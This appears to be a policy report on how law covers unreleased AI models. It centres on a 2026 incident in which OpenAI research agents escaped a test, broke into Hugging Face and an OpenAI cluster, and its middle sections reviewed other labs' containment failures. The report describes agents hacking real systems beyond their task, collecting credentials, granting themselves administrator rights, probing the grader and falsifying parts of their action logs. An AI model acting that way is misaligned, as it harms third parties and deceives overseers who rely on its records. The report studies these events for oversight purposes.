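| 16 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's network | Hugging Face, which had detected and contained the intrusion, disclosed it |
| 19 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 20 and 21 July | | OpenAI connected the two incidents, told Hugging Face, and disclosed its role the next day |

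Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI, the developer of the model behind it. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous system of AI agents had attacked it, but not which model the agents used. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network triggered the alert. Without that alert, OpenAI might still have learned that its model was responsible, because the name of one of its servers appeared in Hugging Face's investigation, but it would have depended on Hugging Face to make the connection.

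OpenAI's earlier failures matter at least as much for regulation as the break-in. It had evidence of the behaviour about six weeks before the attack, and its staff investigated twice without recognising how serious it was. The leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know about the message board another team had seen in May. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. A law that only required monitoring would not have prevented these failures, because the monitoring tool worked on 27 June but staff let the test continue.

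OpenAI (2026) at first described the second model as "pre-release". A week later it clarified that the model was an internal prototype. A law tied to release, such as a duty to test a model before launch, would never have applied to this prototype.

Safeguards on released models also slowed the defence. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' filters blocked its requests because these contained real attack commands. The company switched to a model with published weights, which it ran on its own computers. The attacking agents were running without the usual filters.

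### Why the agents attacked

The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had solved, some of which may have no solution. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and its agents rarely gave up. Agents were more likely to join the others the more reasoning OpenAI allowed them to do.

OpenAI first said the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues later found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the grader worked. They believed it would check how they had reached each answer. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

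Some of the behaviour resembled what people who worry about loss of control have predicted, though it was a long way from a plan to seize power. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real systems, then went ahead after another agent posted its approval. Other agents recognised the activity as unethical and refused to take part. Agents in similar situations could therefore behave very differently, so an inspector who watched only a few might have seen only good behaviour.

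In roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents also falsified small parts of the record of their actions. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use. It found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to the automated grader.

Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but accepted free use of its models. OpenAI set the scope and could redact private information. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the review covered only the week of 7 to 13 July, which left out the missed warnings in May. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more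 than a thousand very long transcripts. Their counts are therefore estimates, but the investigators agree with OpenAI and Hugging Face on the main events.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the tests and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work using that family of research models and locked away the weights. Two days later it halted all training and use of the model behind the attack. On 29 July it shut down another saved version from the same family, which it had missed. Even in an emergency that involved the whole company, OpenAI took more than a week to find every version of the model that was still running.

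OpenAI's longer-term changes cover security, monitoring and training. It restricted internet access across its research computers and put untrusted code in more isolated environments. It extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and tests. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. It paused part of the training of its latest models, and at the end of August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold.

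OpenAI's new monitoring rule applies to any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol that uses tools during training or testing, whether or not the company plans to release it. The rule therefore combines a capability threshold with a duty that begins before release. OpenAI adopted it voluntarily and can drop it.

Some critics think these changes miss the harder problem. The LessWrong commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* objects that OpenAI treats the failure as mostly prosaic. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI partly agrees, since it is changing how it trains models as well as how it contains them. It is harder to check whether the new training works than whether a firewall is in place.

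People also disagreed about whether OpenAI should already have stopped. Under its safety policy, OpenAI promises to halt development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards. For hacking, this level includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several experts who thought the research model had met that description. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, conceded that the wording left room for dispute because it requires exploits "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not say at the time whether the model qualified. If a company and its critics cannot agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold even after the model has broken into a real company, courts would probably struggle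 with similar wording in a statute.

### Other containment failures in 2026

After the OpenAI disclosure, other developers searched their own records. Anthropic reported on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) added a fourth, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. All four happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The partner's instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet.

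The fourth incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other incident of similar severity. The January model did much less damage than OpenAI's agents, but it operated on a real system without authorisation and without Anthropic's knowledge.

The UK AI Security Institute gave models internet access for its tests so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute counted 19 such events in all, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. Security monitoring detected the activity three days after the tests began,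 and the institute contained it within about an hour. The institute thinks a possible cause is that it had not told the agents exactly what they could do on the internet.

An OpenAI model had an accident like the ones at Anthropic. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, had given a fictional target a name that turned out to belong to a real website. The test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, and the model broke into the site, apparently believing that it was part of the exercise. This was mostly the testers' failure. The model attacked the target it was given after being misinformed about its environment, so it did not clearly disobey anyone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) takes a harsher view of Anthropic's own incidents, blaming poor operational security but also its models' motivated reasoning and their willingness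 to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

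### Do hacking tests predict ordinary internal use?

Most of the documented break-ins happened while testers were asking models to hack, with safeguards turned down. An engineer who asks an agent to fix a bug doesn't ask it to hack or turn down its safeguards. OpenAI's research model was also unusual because the company had trained it to persist and to collaborate with other agents, and had given some of its agents far more time to reason than customers can buy.

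When OpenAI repeated the hacking tests with the instructions and software from its products, the tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by up to a factor of 100. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It was already monitoring most of its internal coding agents this way, but not these tests.

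These results are encouraging, though OpenAI calls some of them preliminary. It improved its monitors after studying this incident, so they might do worse against a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen. A hundredfold reduction still leaves some risk when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. The danger might fall by more than a hundredfold, because each misbehaving agent would have fewer others to work with, but nobody has shown this.

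Better evidence about ordinary work comes from the training runs in the months before the attack, including two tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet to complete. The task depended on online files that the agent could not open, so it tried to break into an internal service to get internet access. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a practice social media site. The site had no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself administrator rights on the computer and changed the time.

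The second agent received a reward for what it did, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later found that this kind of probing had increased during one of the training runs that produced the research model. The programmer Willison (2026) suspected early on that training, not just testing, was key to what went wrong. The later findings support this, since some agents had learned to look for forbidden routes before the July test began.

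Ordinary internal work is full of broken links, missing permissions and impossible tasks. An agent that responds to these by looking for a way around the rules could do so during this work as easily as in a test. The July incident is good evidence that this tendency can arise without any instruction to hack, but the test made misbehaviour much more likely, so the incident is a poor guide to how often internal agents will misbehave. The size of the damage probably also depended on the test, which ran thousands of skilled and persistent agents with few safeguards.

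Assessing agents in internal use would be more informative than extrapolating from a hacking test. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a first attempt, a pilot study of such agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment period ended in mid-March, before OpenAI began the training runs that produced the research model, so such assessments would have to be frequent to keep up with new models.

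### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger from the company's own models, including unreleased ones. It concludes that as of July there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. The report argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, that the models are unlikely to be able to carry out complex harmful plans in secret, and that safeguards would probably stop most attempts.

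In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

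How long a low risk rating stays accurate depends on the reason for it. If a model is safe because its developer has trained it well and monitors it closely, a more capable successor might be safe for the same reasons, but if it is safe because it lacks the skill to do serious harm, each improvement weakens the case for a low rating. A method that cannot detect rising risk would then keep producing low ratings after they had stopped being accurate.

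Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it required no redactions. After seeing examples that were missing from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a regulator with only the public report would have been too confident in that monitoring.

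METR had much better access for a second review, on the use of AI to speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. Low risk in July is therefore weak evidence about the models Anthropic has built since.

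### How each side uses the evidence

Advocates of earlier duties now have a clear example: a model that OpenAI never meant to sell harmed a company that had not agreed to be part of the test. The model was well below superintelligence in any ordinary sense, since its agents spent days on an attack that could not improve their scores. A ban covering only superintelligence would not have stopped the attack.

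Those who put capability first can point out that the harm was limited. Hugging Face recovered, nobody is known to have been hurt, and METR still considered catastrophe unlikely because the models were not capable enough. They can add that the attack required unusual skill. A chatbot from 2023 with the same goal, tools and permissions would have failed the test and done no damage.

Both arguments are sound, but neither supports using one criterion alone. The agents' capabilities determined how much damage they could do, and the stage at which OpenAI applied its safeguards determined whether anything would stop them. Requiring developers to contain and monitor models with advanced hacking skills, starting during training, would have covered the July incident while exempting nearly all small research projects. The capability threshold for this requirement would have to be far lower than superintelligence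 and cover hacking specifically.

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence draw a stronger conclusion from METR's doubts. They argue that if developers cannot tell when the risk has risen, they might discover that a model is too capable only after it has done something irreversible. In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the Hugging Face investigators called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last. OpenAI did shut these agents down, but it began doing so 11 days after they escaped on 8 July, and the agents had made little effort to hide from people.

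The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House on 23 July, cites the Hugging Face breach as evidence that AI systems can escape human control, but its reporting requirement may not cover it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill would require reports only of certain severe events that occur outside "structured testing". OpenAI's agents were in a structured test when they attacked Hugging Face.

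## What laws in force require for unreleased models

When OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment on 8 July 2026, California and the European Union already had laws in force that cover some frontier models before release. New York had passed a similar law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the governor of Illinois had signed another the day before the escape. All four laws require companies to write down how they manage the most serious risks, follow what they have written, and tell officials about certain assessments and accidents. None of them sets a level of capability above which a company may not train or use a model.

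### California's SB 53

SB 53 starts to apply when a developer begins training a model above the 10^26 threshold. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Act in a database of AI laws, the Act mainly addresses catastrophic risk from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of such a model. That wording covers every stage of a model's life, but the harm has to be very large. A single incident must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

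Most of the duties that apply before release fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework covering ten topics, three of which directly concern unreleased models. The developer must describe how it protects unreleased weights from outsiders and its own staff, how it reviews risks before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally", and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use.

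The Act sets no minimum standard for any of this. Each company decides how strong its security should be, and the law requires it to follow its own framework. A company that promised to meet RAND's SL4 but only reached SL3 could therefore be sued, while one that met its promise of the weaker SL2 could not. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent about that much on compute and infrastructure every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The fine alone would hardly deter a large developer, although a public finding that it had broken its safety promises might.

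Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they notify the Office in writing of another reasonable schedule. The legislature exempted these summaries, along with incident reports and whistleblower reports, from California's public records law, reasoning that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The public therefore sees only a company's general framework until the company releases the model and publishes a report on it. Other government agencies might not see the summaries either, because the Act lets the Office share incident reports with them but gives no such permission for the summaries.

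Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the penalties section names only large developers, so a smaller one that failed to report an incident would face no fine under the Act.

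SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can go to the attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors and officers every quarter, except with anyone accused in them. That exception is useful against the misuse by leaders that Davidson and colleagues worry about. An engineer outside the safety team has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

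### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act copies most of California's SB 53, including its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. The governor signed the final, amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a guide by the law firm Wiley. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is stricter than California's law in some ways. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident once they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. They will also have to summarize internal risks every quarter, unless a new office in the Department of Financial Services agrees to a different schedule. The office can also write new rules, including additional reporting requirements, without going back to the legislature.

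Large developers will have to file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement names the developer's owners and gives contacts for officials. Officials will then know which companies to ask, but the statement does not list a company's models, and the Act has no whistleblower section.

New York's law applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that SB 53 has no such express limit. The limit matters little for a commercial model, which will have customers in New York. An unreleased model might run only in data centres elsewhere, in which case the law might not apply to it until release. If an employee in Manhattan used the model remotely, a court would have to decide whether that counted as operating in New York.

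Illinois also requires independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes SB 315 as the third state law built on the same template, with mandatory audits as its most notable addition. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the Senate's engrossed version of the bill, requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the company may require the auditor to read them on site without taking notes. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

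The audit covers unreleased models because it checks compliance with the whole framework, including the parts on internal use and unreleased weights. It would catch a company that promised to monitor its internal agents and didn't. It is less suited to catching a company that made weak promises, because the auditor's job under the law is to judge compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, a summary of the law as signed, confirms that audits begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the Act takes effect.

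| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes effect** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| **Model trigger** | More than 10^26 FLOP | Same, with a link to New York | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP, with exceptions; coverage of internal use is disputed |
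| **Framework** | Must cover internal use | Must cover internal use | Must cover internal use, from 2028 | Must cover the whole life of a model, for companies that sign the Code |
| **Regular summaries of internal-use risk** | Every three months by default | Every three months by default | Every three months by default | None |
| **Security before release** | Described in the framework | Described in the framework | Described in the framework | "Adequate" protection for the model and its physical infrastructure |
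| **Incident reports** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| **Whistleblowers** | Protects safety staff | No provision | Protects safety staff | Covered by a separate EU directive |
| **Yearly compliance audit** | No | No | Yes, from 2028 | No |
| **Highest penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater |

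### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if a model used more than 10^25 FLOP in training. Their developers must assess and reduce serious risks, test the models, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act describes these duties briefly, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills in the details. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the Act. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The Commission can now demand information, require access to a model or order its recall.

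Companies that sign the Code agree to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They also agree to update their safety assessment when a model gains new tools or more computing power to run on, if the change is material. Kwon and Casper point out that this keeps the assessment more current than a fixed schedule would. But the Code can only add detail to duties that the Act already imposes, and it is unclear whether the Act covers a model that a company never sells.

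### Does the EU Act cover internal use?

The Act treats models differently from systems. A system is a model set up for some use, with an interface, tools and so on. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that legislators first wrote the Act for systems and added a section on models after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Much of the uncertainty about internal use comes from this late addition.

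The European Commission's *Article 3* defines "placing on the market" as first supplying a system or a model for use on the EU market as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Its definition of "putting into service" mentions only systems, and covers supplying one for first use, including the developer's "own use in the Union". Under Article 2, which sets the Act's scope and is reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 2*, the Act applies to companies that place a system on the market or put it into service, but it applies to general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market.

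If a developer gives its staff in Dublin an unreleased coding agent, it has probably put a system into service for its own use under the EU AI Act. But the Act's duties on systemic risk, security and incident reporting apply at the level of the model inside the agent, and the developer has not sold that model to anyone. Pistillo (2026), in the legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, examines the arguments for and against applying those duties to internally used models and calls the question open.

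The best argument that the Act covers unreleased models comes from Recital 97, part of its explanatory preamble, which says that a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most models in regular internal use, because a company has to connect a model to tools and other software before its staff can do much with it. Apollo Research adds that the Act can also apply to a system run outside the EU if people in the EU use its output. A developer that keeps its servers in California and sends the results to Dublin might therefore still be covered.

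However, a recital helps courts interpret an article but cannot override it, and Article 2 mentions only models placed on the market. Recital 97 also states that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company might say that its internal coding agent falls under this exception. Critics could reply that an agent writing most of the code for the next commercial model is essential to that product.

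The two research exemptions quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* raise a further difficulty. The first covers systems and models that a company develops and uses for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The second covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. A developer might invoke the first for an AI that designs experiments, and the second for any model it is still training and testing.

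The first argument is weak for a commercial developer. Future of Life Institute's *Recital 25* distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product, and later states that other systems used for research remain subject to the Act. Kwon and Casper conclude that using AI to speed up work on commercial models shouldn't qualify. The second argument is better, because some internal models never stop being under development. Apollo Research replies that this exemption ends with any kind of deployment, including internal. That reading is reasonable, but it assumes officials can tell when testing has become use.

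The argument for coverage is strongest for a finished system that employees in the EU rely on every day. It is weakest for a research prototype that runs only in American data centres and that nobody uses outside training and tests, as seems to have been true of the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The Institute for Law & AI reports the view that a model a company is still developing but plans to sell in the EU must comply from the start of its development, and that only enforcement has to wait for the launch.

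### Three gaps in the laws

Kwon and Casper compared SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU rules and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, and found three gaps that could let internal models escape oversight. They did so before Illinois passed its law.

The first gap is unclear scope, as in the EU dispute. The California and New York laws also use the word "extensively" without defining it. It could refer to the number of staff who use the model, the hours it runs, its access to other systems, or how far the company relies on its work. OpenAI's use of the prototype behind the July attack was extensive by some measures, but the company could say it was only testing the model.

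Companies also assess their models at fixed moments, even though the models keep changing. Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that assesses a system in January. In February, it trains the system further every day, connects it to new tools and changes the work it does. By March the system may be much more capable, but the company need not update its disclosures if it regards each change as minor. The quarterly summaries to state officials help only a little. The OpenAI episode lasted less than two months, from late May to July, so it could have begun and ended between two summaries.

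Regulators still know too little about unreleased models. When a company sells a model, officials can learn about it from customers, researchers and competitors. An internal model produces no such evidence unless something goes wrong or an employee speaks up. In the EU, a company that signs the Code gives officials a detailed report on each model it places on the market. If a model stays internal, they mainly get the company's framework, which describes its general approach and includes little about any one model. California and New York officials get summaries of risk assessments without the underlying test data, so they can't independently check the company's conclusions. By contrast, American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit their trial plans before they begin testing.

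Starting in 2028, Illinois's audits should narrow this last gap, because an auditor will be able to see the unredacted documents. But officials will receive a redacted audit report, so they will still depend on the auditor's judgement for anything the company removes.

### Did OpenAI have to report the July incident?

In July, KQED reported that California's law did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the attack on Hugging Face, because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. In *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, an American Enterprise Institute article, Bailey (2026) concluded that the laws of California, Illinois and New York would not have required a report of the incident.

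Both conclusions are probably right, but the California statute is less clear than they suggest. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury. There is no sign that anyone took the weights in July, and nobody is known to have been hurt.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Nothing suggests that Hugging Face's losses came near $1 billion.
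- A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense of the words, but the injury requirement rules this category out too.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, and does so in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This category requires no injury or damage, but it excludes behaviour during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

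KQED's account leaves out that the fourth category doesn't require harm. It also describes the exclusion for tests too broadly, since the exclusion appears only in the fourth category and covers only tests meant to provoke deception of the developer. OpenAI's test was meant to provoke hacking of assigned targets, so it probably wouldn't qualify. An agent that injured someone during a test could also fall under the third category, which has no exclusion for tests.

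OpenAI would still have had good arguments that the fourth category did not apply. Its agents got around its controls, but exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deception. The agents' falsified transcripts are stronger evidence of deception, although OpenAI found no changes to the logs that its monitors use. The state would also have had to show that the behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks developers cannot judge that with confidence. The law also covers only frontier models, and no public figure shows whether OpenAI used more than 10^26 operations to train the prototype. The law therefore probably did not require a report, but a prosecutor could have argued that it did.

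The New York and Illinois laws use the same four categories, so the same doubts would arise. But neither law was in force in July, so OpenAI had no obligations under them at the time.

It is less certain that the EU's AI Act required OpenAI to disclose the incident, because that depends more on interpretation. The Institute for Law & AI reports that OpenAI did disclose it to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises frontier models. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits, but the Institute thinks "property" here appears to mean physical objects, and the agents did not damage any.

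The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice define serious incidents more broadly, to include serious cybersecurity breaches. Under the Code, an attack by a model can count as well as an attack on one, and the duty also applies when a model was only indirectly involved. Neither document binds a court, but OpenAI had signed the Code, and the Commission has said it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow it.

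In the Institute's view, the prototype could not have triggered the duty on its own because it was never on the EU market. OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, on 9 July, the day after the agents escaped but before they broke into Hugging Face. Once Sol's involvement made the incident reportable, the report had to cover the prototype too. So if the prototype had acted alone and done the same damage, OpenAI might have had no duty to report it.

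Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the Code's deadlines: an initial report within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The table below counts each deadline from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the attack.

| Law | In force at the time? | Did it require a report? | Who would receive it, and by when |
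|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | Probably not, though the deception category is arguable | Office of Emergency Services, by 4 August |
| RAISE Act | No | No | Office in the Department of Financial Services, by 23 July |
| SB 315 | No | No | State emergency agency and attorney general, by 23 July |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but the Commission could not yet enforce it | Probably, under the Commission's guidelines and the Code; doubtful under the Act's own definition | AI Office, between 22 July and 4 August |

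New York's deadline might have come sooner if the law had been in force. It runs from when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and OpenAI's staff had seen worrying activity since May. California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, which gives a company that misreads the early signs more time.

OpenAI told the public about its role on 21 July, before any of these deadlines, but a company that preferred silence could have used the gaps in the law to keep the incident secret. According to the Institute, OpenAI did not tell the AI Office about another incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it reported the Australian Medicare breach.

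Ordinary criminal law might also apply. The Institute sees a plausible case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, but courts would have to decide whether a company can have the required intent when its agent breaks into a system without instructions. A prosecution would come only after the harm, and only if officials learned about it.

### How California is implementing and revising its law

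In a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53's approach "trust but verify". The law leaves it to companies, which know the most about their own models, to design their safety practices and disclose the evidence, while the government checks their claims. The report says that early decisions about which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports will shape California's oversight for years. The contributors know the subject well, but some have since joined organisations with an interest in the outcome, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

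So far, the law relies much more on trusting developers than on checking what they do. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The statute supports this criticism, since it provides for no inspectors or audits and does not let the Office of Emergency Services demand a technical investigation after an incident. The attorney general's department has general powers to investigate, but it would need a reason to use them.

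Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the light approach is a strength because disclosure leaves companies free to experiment and lets lawmakers base later rules on demonstrated rather than hypothetical risks. This is a fair argument against imposing detailed technical standards early. But it depends on the state learning about demonstrated risks, and the law's definition of a critical safety incident lets companies leave many of them unreported.

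California has begun to reconsider that definition. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED he still thinks the law is strong but doesn't consider the work finished. Executive Order N-9-26 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to recommend amendments, including a definition that covers loss of control like the July incident. SB 53 itself requires the Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it.

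The Institute for Law & AI recommends requiring frontier developers to report some events even if no one is harmed, including theft of unreleased weights, a model circumventing its developer's controls, and a model carrying out a cyberattack on its own. The duty would cover all of a developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training, so the amount of compute OpenAI had used for the prototype would not matter. Companies would also have to report near misses, and the state could compel records and testimony.

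Under these amendments, OpenAI would have had to report the July attack. It might also have had to report its agents' activity in late May, but staff who did not recognise how serious that activity was might not have filed a report. The Institute would therefore also require companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting incidents by failing to look for them.

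## Costs, secrecy and incentives when duties begin before release

California may soon require companies to report more of their internal incidents. Legal duties also affect how companies behave before an incident occurs, and the effect depends largely on what triggers the duties. A compute threshold encourages developers to train models just below it, and a threshold based on test results discourages them from running difficult tests. If duties begin only at release, a developer can postpone or avoid them by letting only its own staff use its best model.

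### Why a company might keep its best model inside

A company can profit from a model without selling it. *Under the Radar*, an essay from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's policies, cites Anthropic's figures for the second quarter of 2026. Output of production code per employee was eight times the company's average before 2025, and AI wrote more than 80% of the code. Selling such a model also helps competitors, who can use it for their own research or train cheaper models on its outputs. For this reason, Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research.

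A duty at release affects the gap between the models available to a company and those available to the public. Suppose a company finishes a better model every three months, lets its staff use it immediately, and normally releases it a month later. Then a new law, starting with Model 2, requires a three-month safety review before release but doesn't restrict internal use.

| Month | Staff use | Public uses, without the review | Public uses, with the review |
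|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Model 2 | Model 1 | Model 1 |
| 1 | Model 2 | Model 2 | Model 1 |
| 3 | Model 3 | Model 2 | Model 1 |
| 4 | Model 3 | Model 3 | Model 2 |
| 6 | Model 4 | Model 3 | Model 2 |
| 7 | Model 4 | Model 4 | Model 3 |

The review keeps the public one or two models behind at all times, whereas without it the public would have the company's best model two months out of every three. The company loses some sales, but it can keep selling the older model while using the new one to help build the next. If this cuts the time between models to six weeks, the public falls two or three models behind, even though the review takes no longer.

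If the same review had to happen before internal use, staff and customers would both get the model three months later, and staff would still get it one month before customers. The company would lose much more than it would from a review before release, because staff could not use the new model for research in the meantime. It would therefore have a strong reason to describe everyday work as "testing".

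Gaps between internal and public models also arise without any law. The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 the leading companies' internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones. Engineers need time to train a model to refuse harmful requests and to make it cheaper to run. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, describes an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and that the company planned to keep internal for months. A long internal period is therefore weak evidence that a company is avoiding regulation.

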